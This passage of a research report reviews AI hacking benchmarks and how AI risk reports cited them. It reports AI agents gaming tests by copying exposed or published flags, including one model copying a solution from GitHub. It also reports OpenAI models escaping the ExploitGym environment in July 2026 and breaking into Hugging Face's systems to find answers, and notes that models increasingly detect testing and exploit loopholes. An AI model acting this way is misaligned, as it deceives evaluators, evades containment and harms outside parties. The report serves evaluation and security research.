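| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 |
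| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 |

GPT-5.5's score works out to 110 successes and seven failures, and all seven failures were refusals. The benchmark is saturated for a model this good, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the model from a stronger one.

The two scores at the bottom of the table measure the models' safeguards. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt before taking any action, so its score of zero doesn't measure its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the account. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may also have changed between the runs. A reader who compared only the success rates would badly misjudge which of these models could do the most harm if someone got past their safeguards.

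The budget also affected the scores. DeepSeek v4 Flash made an average of 145 tool calls per attempt, nearly ten times the number of steps that the 2024 agents had. When Kassianik and colleagues counted only successes that cost at most $0.80, its score fell to 76.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell by 18.8 percentage points. The rise from 17.5% in 2024 reflects larger budgets and different scaffolds as well as better models. Contamination may also have contributed, since solutions to the tasks had been public for more than two years.

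Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had already asked for harder tests in early 2025. It wrote that Cybench measures a "precursor" of catastrophic hacking ability and does not directly test, for example, whether a model can find the kind of unknown flaw that only elite hackers find. The foundation wanted benchmarks that could "rule in" a risk, where a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Cybench was better suited to ruling risks out, because an agent that can't solve short puzzles when given a fair chance is unlikely to manage a long attack on a defended company. Solving nearly all the puzzles doesn't show that an agent could manage such an attack.

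### How agents got the flags

Milner and colleagues (2026) examined agents' logs for 1,056 flags recovered from four benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF and Cybench. Agents had visibly attacked the target before obtaining 72.9% of the flags. They had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning that human reviewers accepted. For the remaining 16.2%, the logs contained neither a visible attack nor accepted reasoning. This share was highest on Cybench, at 31.0%.

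The clearest example is Robust CBC, Cybench's hardest task, which has a first solve time of almost 25 hours. All six models in the study recovered its flag without carrying out the intended attack, because the flag was exposed where an agent could read it. No model obtained this flag in 2024, even with the subtasks. Either the older models missed the exposed flag, or it was exposed only in the version of the task used in 2026. In both cases, a score that credits the newer models with solving a 25-hour problem greatly overstates what they did.

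Of the unsupported flags, 151 had been exposed in this way and only 17 came from contamination, meaning that the model had remembered or looked them up. Looking up answers can still matter a lot when agents have internet access. Milner and colleagues cite a separate study in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07% and several of the submitted flags came from published solutions.

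They also describe a Cybench run in which Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server. It found the organisers' solution on the code-sharing site GitHub and copied the flag from there. The model had no other way to get the flag, so this case reflects a fault in the test set-up as well as a shortcut by the agent. Similar faults may help explain why the median model in the study recovered flags in only 36% of Cybench runs, far below the scores that Kassianik and colleagues reported for similar models. Such faults may also mean that the 31.0% is too high for Cybench in general.

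Counting only the flags that followed a visible attack lowered the models' scores by 17–23% across the four benchmarks. On Cybench this mostly preserved the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean no change. Cybench could therefore still give a reasonable idea of which of these models was better at hacking, even where its scores were too high. An assessor deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs to know its actual level of ability, and the logs are as important as the flags for judging that.

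## Benchmarks built from real software flaws

Contest puzzles are easy to score, but nobody depends on the software in them. The Illinois studies of 2024 attacked software that people use, but outsiders could not easily repeat them. In 2025 and 2026, university researchers built three large benchmarks, CVE-Bench, CyberGym and ExploitGym, from real software flaws. Outsiders can run these benchmarks and score the results automatically, and several AI developers now do.

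### Forty critical web flaws

Kang's group at Illinois published the first of the three, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. It contains 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications, including WordPress plugins, a mail server and tools for running AI models. All the flaws entered the CVE catalogue between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and are rated critical, with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10.

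Zhu and colleagues wrote that governments, companies and researchers were trying to test agents' hacking ability, but that existing tests relied on puzzles or on too few real flaws. They applied this criticism to two of their own group's 2024 studies, which by their count covered 25 flaws, some of only medium severity, and accepted just one type of attack on each.

In CVE-Bench, an agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight outcomes, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unavailable. A grading program installed alongside each application checks for these outcomes. The researchers produced a working exploit for every flaw, which shows that each task is possible. Each exploit took 5 to 24 hours of work, or between 200 and 960 hours for the set. They published the code and data.

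Agents attack each application under two conditions, with and without the catalogue's description of the flaw. The group again calls the second condition "zero-day", although all the flaws were public.

Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds, with five attempts per flaw and up to 30 steps per attempt. According to their results section, the best scaffold exploited 13% of the flaws without a description and 25% with one. The abstract gives 13% as the best result overall, and *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later study of hacking agents, lists the original scores as at most 10% and 12.5%. All these figures are far below the 87% that the group had reported for GPT-4 with descriptions a year earlier. The new flaws were probably harder on average, which supports Rohlf's suspicion that the first sample was too easy. The agents also had fewer steps than in the earlier study, where one successful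 attack took 100.

Stanford's scaffold for Cybench exploited only one of the 40 flaws when it had the descriptions. Zhu and colleagues explain that it suits tasks with a clear target, whereas a real application has to be explored first. Another scaffold, AutoGPT, did better without descriptions than with them, because it sometimes came across an easier flaw than the one in the catalogue. CVE-Bench counts any of the eight outcomes as a success, whichever flaw the agent used. This is reasonable for judging whether a site is in danger, but a success doesn't show that the agent could exploit the flaw described to it.

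The 2024 studies still have some weaknesses. With 40 tasks, a score of 13% is consistent with a true success rate of about 5% to 26%. Zhu and colleagues did not test automatic scanners on their own, although one of their scaffolds used one, sqlmap. Of that scaffold's successes without a description, 68% came from getting into a database. Later auditors also found faults in the scoring. The group corrected these in a second version and then changed one of the success criteria, according to *CyberEvolver*, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

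The US government's AI Safety Institute helped develop CVE-Bench, and two foundations, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, partly funded it. People whose job was to assess AI risk were therefore involved before any AI developer reported a score on it.

OpenAI came to use CVE-Bench regularly. Its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, lists results on CVE-Bench, professional-level contest tasks and a cyber range. The model scored 80% on CVE-Bench, up from 53% for an earlier model, according to the commentary *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*. OpenAI used the tests to inform a formal decision under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and concluded that the model was very capable at hacking but did not reach the "High" level.

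OpenAI held that excelling on all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as High. A low CVE-Bench score could therefore keep a model below High. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* objects that a developer should either treat a model that excels on every test as High or use a harder test. The objection became more pressing as scores rose, because a test on which models score very high can hardly rule any of them out. OpenAI listed CVE-Bench again in its card for GPT-5.2-Codex, and in February 2026 the card for GPT-5.3-Codex reported 90%, according to *CyberEvolver*. That score was for the original version of the benchmark and apparently covered only 34 of the 40 tasks.

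### CyberGym and 1,507 crashes

Preparing flaws by hand limits the size of a benchmark. Wang, Shi and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) avoided most of this work in *CyberGym* by using flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already found. OSS-Fuzz tests open-source programs by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of random inputs until one causes a fault. It saves that input and keeps checking whether the developers have fixed the flaw. *CyberGym* uses these records for 1,507 tasks in 188 projects, including widely used software for video, encryption and networking.

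The agent receives a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The median description has 24 words, and the median project has 387,491 lines of code. An automated grader runs the input on the versions of the program from before and after the patch. The input must crash only the unpatched version. If it crashes both, it has triggered something other than the patched flaw.

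The best score without extended reasoning was 17.9%, by Claude Sonnet 4. Because the benchmark has so many tasks, that score is consistent with true success rates of only about 16% to 20%. A nearly identical score on Cybench, which has fewer tasks, is consistent with 9% to 32%. GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0% with extended reasoning, but the group tested this on a sample of 300 tasks, so the range is wider, at about 18% to 27%.

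Different models and scaffolds solved different tasks. Four scaffolds running GPT-4.1 had similar scores, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best of them alone. A single agent's score therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can try several agents.

The group can also vary how much information the agent gets. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws when given only the source code. Adding the description, as in the main test, raised this to about 9%. Adding a record of where the program had crashed, or the patch, helped much more. The version with the patch imitates an attacker who works backwards from a new patch.

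Much of this material was public, so the models may have seen it in training. Wang and colleagues compared how often four models reproduced flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. But the later groups had only 88 to 142 flaws each, too few to detect a moderate effect. GPT-4.1, for example, reproduced 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones.

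In Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), Zhun Wang, a doctoral student with a background in security, says the group wanted more realistic and challenging tasks to understand what agents could do in practice. The CyberGym paper's conclusion expresses the hope that the benchmark will "contribute to the broader AI safety landscape". All six authors were at Berkeley, and the acknowledgements name only the US National Science Foundation. Unlike Cybench and CVE-Bench, CyberGym seems to have reached developers without money from a foundation concerned with AI risk.

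### Flaws that nobody had reported

Some of the agents' wrong answers revealed unknown flaws or incomplete patches. In 759 cases, an agent's input crashed the patched version of a program. Of these inputs, 35 also crashed the newest version, and the researchers traced them to nine previously unknown flaws, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. The researchers also found 18 cases in which the original patch had not completely fixed the flaw.

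They then had agents look for any flaw at all in the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found seven unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22. Four of these were the same, which leaves 25 and brings the total to 34. (The paper's introduction attributes ten flaws to the main test instead of nine, but then the total would be 35.)

These 34 flaws were zero-days in the ordinary sense, unlike those in the Illinois studies. The group reported all of them to the software's maintainers, who had patched ten by the time of the paper. GPT-5 found roughly one flaw for every 20 projects searched, in software that OSS-Fuzz was already testing continuously. However, the evidence for each flaw was a crash, and many crashes give an attacker no control over the machine.

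CyberGym's focus on crashes also limits what its main score measures. The benchmark covers errors in how programs use memory, mostly in C and C++, and leaves out other kinds of flaws, such as the login and database flaws that make up much of CVE-Bench. A model could therefore do well on one benchmark and poorly on the other.

Wang and colleagues note in a later version of the paper that Anthropic has reported CyberGym results in several system cards for its Claude models. They also cite reports on two Chinese model families, Kimi and Z.AI's GLM. These documents show that developers chose to run the test, but not that any release depended on the score.

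By June 2026, the score no longer did much to distinguish the best models. OpenAI reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5 (Neowin, *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*). A year earlier, the best score had been about 20%. The Berkeley group has since released a broader test, built from 920 flaws in 139 projects, in which agents have to find the flaw, trigger it and write the patch (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, *CyberGym-E2E*, 2026).

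### From a crash to a working exploit

Turning a crash into control of a machine is a separate skill, and even specialists find it hard. Two groups decided to test language models on it at about the same time. According to Decipher, Nico Schiller's adviser at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany had the idea in February 2026 after discussions with Google researchers. Schiller had started a prototype when one of CyberGym's authors gave a talk at the institute and mentioned that Berkeley was planning something similar. The two groups then worked together, with colleagues at two other American universities, and published the result in May.

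*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 898 tasks. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, many of them from CyberGym. Another 185 involve V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and 193 involve the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to build an exploit that runs unauthorized code, and must retrieve a flag to prove that the exploit works. A second AI agent then reads the log to judge whether the exploit used the flaw described.

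| Model | Flags retrieved | Flags retrieved through the intended flaw | Solved again with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The official score is the middle column, 17.5% for Mythos Preview and 13.4% for GPT-5.5. It measures whether an agent could exploit a particular flaw, which a defender might want to know when a new one is published. The first column is a better measure of whether an agent can break into a program at all. GPT-5.5 got 90 of its 210 flags through a flaw other than the intended one, usually one that it noticed while studying the intended flaw. In a few cases, an agent decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for another.

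The last column is closest to an attack on a well-maintained system. Operating systems and browsers have standard defences against this kind of exploit, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. These defences are off in the main test. When the researchers turned them on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, most of the exploits failed, but the two best models still succeeded on dozens of tasks between them.

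The comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 isn't quite even. Mythos Preview had some extra instructions, and only a Claude model judged its logs, while two judges from different companies checked the GPT-5.5 results. In a trial on 58 logs, the Claude judge made two mistakes, wrongly accepting two of the 28 exploits that had used a different flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, too few to change the models' order.

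More time helped the best model a great deal. In a separate run, Mythos Preview had 127 successes after two hours and 204 after six, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the centre behind the project. Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about half an hour. A two-hour limit therefore understates what a patient attacker could do with a strong model.

All these figures are for models without their usual safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic switched off their content filters for the researchers under special access programmes. With OpenAI's ordinary filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action.

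Nobody knows the highest possible score because, unlike in CVE-Bench, the researchers don't have a working exploit for every task. Some of the flaws may only ever cause a crash. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the researchers estimated by email that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with the defences off. On that estimate, the highest possible score with the defences off is 60–70%, so comparing a model's score with 100% would overstate its room for improvement.

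### Developers as partners and users

Seven of ExploitGym's 16 authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and company researchers were involved from the first discussions. According to a note in the paper, the academics developed the design and methods, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped with some of the experiments. The paper presents the benchmark as useful to defenders, who need to know which flaws are dangerous, and as "essential for AI safety and responsible model deployment".

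Berkeley's Jingxuan He, a co-author of the ExploitGym paper, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Z.AI as users of the benchmark in a Bloomberg interview carried by The Star, *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm*. OpenAI confirms in its technical report on the incident described below that it runs ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking ability. Anthropic collaborated on the Claude Mythos Preview results, according to the ExploitGym paper, and made the benchmark part of its evaluation of that model, according to Berkeley RDI. For Microsoft and Z.AI, the evidence is Jingxuan He's statement, though Z.AI's use of CyberGym makes its use of ExploitGym more plausible.

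Scores from different testers don't match well. In June 2026 OpenAI reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5, or 233 of the 898 tasks, nearly twice the 120 in the paper. More time, a different scaffold or a different way of counting could each explain the gap. In the same announcement, OpenAI also reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version. Comparing OpenAI's two scores with each other gives better evidence than comparing either with the paper's.

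OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about its launch. If OpenAI used the standard settings and the authors' estimate is right, the model solved about 61–71% of the solvable tasks. It also scored 100% on *ExploitBench* (2026), a smaller test of exploits against browser engines, but only 39.0% on a new version made from flaws of the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included information about the old ones.

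On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. It based this on internal evaluations and expert assessments. At release, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. It had earlier announced tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. ExploitGym was one of the hacking tests with published scores for Astra, but that doesn't establish how much it influenced OpenAI's decision about Astra's level, especially compared with the experts' judgement.

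### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers. The benchmark's normal instructions tell the agent to exploit one named flaw and treat any other route as a failure, but the models were not following these instructions. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* suggests that impossible tasks may have made cheating more likely, since an agent that keeps trying eventually runs out of legitimate options.

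Jingxuan He told Bloomberg that the benchmark's authors had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built in a way to detect them. Models had cheated before, but only inside the test environment and with the material provided there. In the authors' own experiments, agents could reach only approved sites for installing software, partly to stop them from searching for answers. The AI judge can disqualify a stolen answer, but it checks the log only after the agent has finished, too late to protect anyone outside the test.

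Jingxuan He concluded that people who run such tests must now assume that a model may not solve a task in the intended way, and that testing software must be more secure. He called the incident "a very clear signal for everyone" and argued for safer programming languages and for formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software behaves as specified. In future, he said, developers should have to provide "formal guarantees" that an AI cannot attack the software around it. This standard is much stricter than the usual practice of isolating a test and watching for problems. Hacking tests in particular call for strictness because a model that does well on them is, by definition, good at getting past barriers.

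Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It also encouraged other developers to do the same.

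## How risk and policy reports cited the studies

In November 2023, governments meeting at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the review, and about 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated experts to advise its writers. The writers address policymakers but don't recommend policies, and their reports have gone to later summits in Seoul, Paris and India.

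The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings in May 2024. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. A short update to the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out that October, and the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026.

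University studies of hacking supplied much of the evidence on cyberattacks in the first two reports and a smaller share in the October update. The report writers usually described the difficulty of the attacks more cautiously than the studies' titles did. They were less careful about what the researchers had tested, and sometimes overlooked a human operator's role or the difference between a new flaw and a published one. The table compares their main claims with the studies they cited.

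| Report | Study cited | Claim | Does the study support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Illinois website study | AI can hack "a highly insecure website" on its own | Yes |
| May 2024 | AutoAttacker and the Vienna Linux study | The same | Partly: the agents worked alone, but not on websites |
| May 2024 | PentestGPT | The same | No: a person ran the commands |
| May 2024 | Illinois website study | AI can't carry out multi-step attacks that need longer planning | Partly: GPT-4 exploited two of the five hard flaws |
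| January 2025 | Illinois team study | Teams of agents can find "previously unknown" flaws | No: the flaws were public, but the researchers withheld them from the agents |
| January 2025 | PentestGPT | Since May 2024, reasoning modules have let AI solve easy and medium puzzles | Partly: the system dates from 2023 and had a human operator |
| January 2025 | EnIGMA | Better tools have let AI solve easy and medium puzzles | Yes |
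| January 2025 | Cybench | AI's "vulnerability detection rates" rose from 10% to 17.5% | The figures are right, but they are shares of puzzles solved |
| January 2025 | Cybench | Unaided AI could not solve puzzles that took the best human teams over 11 minutes | Yes, for agents limited to 15 steps |
| October 2025 | CVE-Bench | AI can find and patch flaws and compete with top human teams | Very little: agents exploited at most 13% of flaws without a description, and the test involved no patching or human teams |
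| October 2025 | Carnegie Mellon network study | AI is weak at whole attacks on its own, so people working with AI are the main near-term threat | Only the first half |

### An insecure website and a novice hacker

In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated attacks well enough to favour attackers over defenders. They wrote, citing four studies, that AI could already complete basic challenges and narrow tasks by itself, such as hacking a highly insecure website.

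The Illinois study of practice websites fits this claim best. The researchers built flaws into the sites on purpose, so "highly insecure" is a fair description. It is also more modest than the paper's title, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*. The writers left out the paper's most alarming passages, about the flaw its agent found on a real website and the supposed "concrete harm" from AI models.

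The writers supported the opposite claim, that AI could not yet carry out multi-step attacks, by citing Google DeepMind's tests, a New York University study of capture-the-flag tasks and, again, the Illinois website study. But GPT-4 sometimes managed difficult attacks in the Illinois study, succeeding twice on hard flaws. AutoAttacker is also hard to reconcile with the claim, since most of its tasks combined several techniques and GPT-4 nearly always succeeded. The writers could have answered that GPT-4 needed a lot of preparation, but they cited AutoAttacker only as evidence of basic ability.

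The interim report also contains a diagram credited to the Illinois website study. It shows a "novice hacker" giving a model textbooks and other security documents and telling it to attack a website. The model finds an attack by trial and error and reports back. This use of the agent is plausible, but nobody had tested it. No novice took part in the study, and the researchers wrote the detailed prompt themselves. The agent did far worse without that prompt.

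Eight months later, the January 2025 edition stated that experts had to add a good deal of specialist knowledge to make AI effective at tasks such as exploiting flaws. It also stated that this had not changed since the interim report, which is hard to reconcile with the novice in the diagram.

The interim report gives no source for a related claim, that AI reduces the cost, know-how and expertise needed for cyberattacks. It could have cited the cost estimate that the Illinois group had published for its website attacks, with a warning about the estimate's assumptions. There was less evidence to cite on expertise, because none of the four studies measured how much a model helped an unskilled attacker.

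The writers also predicted that better planning could lead to much more capable attacks, including attacks in which AI exploits flaws at scale without human direction. The network studies of 2025 only partly support this. In the Carnegie Mellon study, models did far better once Incalmo's ordinary software carried out their instructions, so planning was not the only difficulty.

The writers cite all four studies in their discussion of deliberate misuse. In a separate passage, they list the ability to find and exploit software flaws among the abilities that could make people more likely to lose control of AI. There they cite the DeepMind tests but none of the four studies, which contain little or nothing about loss of control.

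### Puzzles counted as vulnerabilities

The January 2025 edition had more studies to draw on. It judged that AI had become better at attacking since May 2024 but "still cannot beat human experts". It cited the Illinois website study, AutoAttacker and the New York study to show that AI had earlier managed only simple attacks. The interim report had cited the New York study to show what AI could not do. A study in which models solve some tasks and fail others can support either claim, but a reader who sees only a reference number can't tell which result the report is citing.

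The January edition also presented PentestGPT as progress since the interim report, although the interim report had already cited it. The January edition cites the 2024 conference version, which may explain the mistake.

A chart in the same section shows how AI has improved at "finding cyber vulnerabilities autonomously". Its caption gives detection rates on Cybench of 10% for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June. These figures are actually the shares of puzzles the models solved, and many of the puzzles have little to do with finding flaws in the kind of software organisations run.

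The apparent improvement on Cybench comes from three puzzles out of 40. It would have disappeared if the caption had extended to o1-preview, which came out in September and solved only four puzzles. Contamination may also have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

The chart includes two other tests. In one, AI looked for flaws in software from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and a US health research agency. GPT-4o detected 21% of the flaws and o1 detected 79%. In the other, a set of OpenAI's own high-school-level puzzles, the score rose from 20% to 43%. Only the AI Cyber Challenge test measured the detection of vulnerabilities, so it is the best evidence for the chart's title. Scores also changed much more on this test than on Cybench.

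The January edition describes another Cybench result more accurately. It reports that no model working without guidance solved a puzzle that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. But it doesn't mention the tight limits on the agents' steps and memory, so a policymaker might have taken the 11 minutes as a limit on what AI could do in general.

The writers gave sensible general warnings about benchmarks. Scores can be too high because models have seen the tasks or solutions in training, or too low because testers fail to bring out a model's full ability. They also noted that success rates leave out near misses, which a human operator could easily complete. Cybench's subtask scores show partial progress on unsolved tasks, but nobody in the study tested whether a person could easily finish those tasks.

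Elsewhere the writers list the lack of human baselines as a gap in the evidence, though in the same section they cite Cybench's human solving times, which were an early attempt to fill that gap.

Some of this evidence was out of date by the time the report was published in January 2025. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced early results for its model o3. Bengio added a note saying that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written.

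### How a withheld flaw became an unknown one

The least accurate citation in the January 2025 edition concerns the Illinois group's team of agents. According to the edition, such teams can find "previously unknown ('zero-day') vulnerabilities, albeit not highly complicated ones". But the CVE catalogue had already published all 14 flaws listed in the study, between 1 February and 24 May 2024. The flaws were public, though the researchers had kept them from the agents.

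Some of this confusion is understandable, because *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* defines a zero-day vulnerability in two ways. The abstract of the revised version defines it as one "unknown to the agent ahead of time", while the background section defines it as one unknown to whoever runs the system. In that section, the Illinois researchers argue that such flaws are especially harmful because the people running the system can't prepare for them, and cite a major attack on Microsoft in 2021 as an example. This argument concerns zero-days in the ordinary sense, but the experiment tested only whether an agent could exploit a flaw without being told about it.

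The term first meant unknown to the agent, then unknown to the system's operator, and finally, in the January edition, "previously unknown" without qualification. TechSpot and the OECD's incident monitor had already used the term even more loosely.

The January edition's glossary makes the problem worse by defining a zero-day as "an undiscovered or unpatched security flaw". By that definition, a flaw that has been public for a year is still a zero-day if nobody has patched it. The Illinois flaws might therefore qualify as zero-days, even though they were already known.

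The same section uses the phrase "previously unknown" for a flaw that Google's Big Sleep system discovered in SQLite, a widely used database program. That flaw really was new. A reader of both sentences would reasonably assume that Google and the Illinois group had achieved the same kind of result.

A published flaw mainly threatens people who have not yet protected themselves against it, while a flaw that nobody has reported threatens everyone who runs the software, including those who install every patch immediately. The study suggests that prompt patching would help a great deal, but an official who believed that cheap teams of agents were finding new flaws might conclude that it offers little protection.

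On one website in the study, an agent used a different flaw from the one in the catalogue. This is closer to the January edition's description, but the researchers don't say whether anyone had reported the flaw before.

The phrase "albeit not highly complicated ones" shows that the writers did more than repeat the paper's title, but it qualifies only how complicated the flaws were and doesn't correct the mistake about their novelty. The study would have supported the claim that teams of agents could exploit some recently published web flaws without being told about them.

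### The missing 87%

In their discussions of cyberattacks, the May 2024, January 2025 and October 2025 reports neither mention the best-known Illinois result, that GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 published flaws, nor cite the April 2024 paper it came from. The May interim report came out only a month after that paper, perhaps too soon to include it. The January report came out nine months after it and cites the group's February and June papers, but gives no reason for leaving out the April one. Its writers may have shared the critics' doubts about the April study or thought the June paper replaced it.

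All three reports nevertheless discuss the danger that the April study examined, that attackers may use a flaw after it becomes public but before everyone has patched it. The interim report mentions this danger without citing a source. The January edition cites research on Heartbleed, a flaw that left systems exposed for weeks after a patch was available. Citing Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Bengio and colleagues report in the October update that the time for dealing with a newly disclosed flaw has shrunk to days in some cases.

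The April study would have been relevant in all three places because it showed that an agent could turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack. To cite it, the writers would have had to explain that the sample was small and that working exploits for most of the flaws were already online. They left out some useful evidence but avoided giving officials a percentage that was easy to misread.

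### Competitions, company reports and real attacks

In the interim report, five of the six studies cited as evidence of what AI attackers could or couldn't do came wholly or partly from universities. The October 2025 update used a wider range of sources. Its passage on cyberattacks cites 20 works: six government or police publications, five publications from AI companies, six research papers that tested AI agents or tools, and three surveys or analyses. None of the six research papers appears in the cyberattack sections of the two earlier reports. Some turnover was inevitable because the update was meant to cover new developments, but the change also shows how quickly such reviews can stop citing a hacking study.

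The update still cites the Illinois group's CVE-Bench, as one of six sources for the claim that AI can discover and patch software flaws and compete with top human teams in hacking competitions. CVE-Bench adds little support for any part of that claim. The AI Cyber Challenge results are much stronger evidence on finding and patching flaws. According to the update, AI identified 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. Another of the six sources, a 2021 survey of AI-based threats, predates ChatGPT, so it can't show what AI could do in 2025.

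The update's citation of the Carnegie Mellon network study is more misleading. Bengio and colleagues cite the study, along with the NCSC and an Anthropic post, for the claim that AI has significant weaknesses in carrying out full attacks without human guidance. This is true of models that wrote their own commands, but the update omits the study's main finding, that models succeeded far more often with Incalmo.

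The Carnegie Mellon study gives little support for the update's next conclusion, that people working with AI are the main near-term threat. The software that helped the model succeed was written in advance, and nobody had to guide the model during the attack. PentestGPT, with a person entering its commands, got nothing from any of the ten networks. That person was not free to direct the attack, so the result doesn't rule out a threat from skilled people using AI. But the study points more directly to another danger, that someone could build a good set of tools once and many unskilled attackers could then use it.

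The update cites PoCGen, a tool that generates exploits for flaws in published software packages, as one source for the claim that defenders can use AI to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. Defenders use such exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, but attackers could use the same tool to break in.

The update puts an asterisk on sources published by AI companies and on preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. This helps readers judge how independent the evidence is, but it misses some connections. Anthropic took part in the Carnegie Mellon study, which has no asterisk because only a minority of its authors worked for a company. Two posts by Anthropic and Google also lack an asterisk, apparently by mistake. The asterisks don't cover funding from foundations concerned with AI risk, which partly supported CVE-Bench.

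The October update relies on threat reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and on a report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, for evidence of actual misuse. The companies described criminal and state-linked groups using AI to translate technical material, analyse published flaws and write code for hacking tools. The February 2026 edition gives this kind of evidence more prominence. In it, Bengio and colleagues list the growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks among the notable developments since January 2025, and they attribute that evidence to AI companies' security analyses.

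Company reports show whether attackers actually use these models, which the university studies could not. But outsiders can rarely check the reports, and each company sees only the attackers it catches using its own products. Anyone can inspect and rerun a university benchmark, but no one defends the targets during the test, and the attacker is a researcher.

The February 2026 edition also warns that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests. Five months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to ExploitGym.

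Some of the researchers behind the studies also worked on the reports. Percy Liang, a co-author of Cybench, was a senior adviser to the January 2025 edition, which cites Cybench several times. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute helped write the same edition and co-wrote the study that supplied its figures for the AI Cyber Challenge. Daniel Kang of the Illinois group informally reviewed the February 2026 edition, as did people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Because of these overlaps, the writers could have learned of a study from a colleague as easily as from a literature search. The overlaps are no sign of bias, since expert reviews often draw on the people who know a field best. As a reviewer, Kang also had a chance to correct how the 2026 edition described his group's work, though the acknowledgements don't record what he commented on.

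## Where developers' own hacking tests came from

AI developers decided to test their models for hacking before universities had published much about it. The Vienna group's first paper came out in July 2023, and the Illinois papers that made the subject widely known followed in early 2024. The table lists those dates alongside what developers and governments were doing.

| Date | Developers and governments | Universities |
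|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI starts recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 | |
| February 2023 | Jade Leung of OpenAI and two others hold a workshop on dangerous capability evaluations | |
| March 2023 | OpenAI reports on GPT-4's hacking ability | |
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues list hacking as a dangerous capability | |
| July and August 2023 | | First Vienna paper; PentestGPT |
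| September 2023 | Anthropic promises hacking tests and publishes sample tasks | |
| November 2023 | Britain launches its AI Safety Institute | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI makes cybersecurity one of four risks it tracks | |
| February 2024 | The British institute reports that it has begun testing models before release | Illinois study of practice websites |
| March 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes hacking tests of Gemini; Anthropic reports on Claude 3 | |
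| April 2024 | | Illinois study of published flaws |

### Commitments made before the Illinois papers

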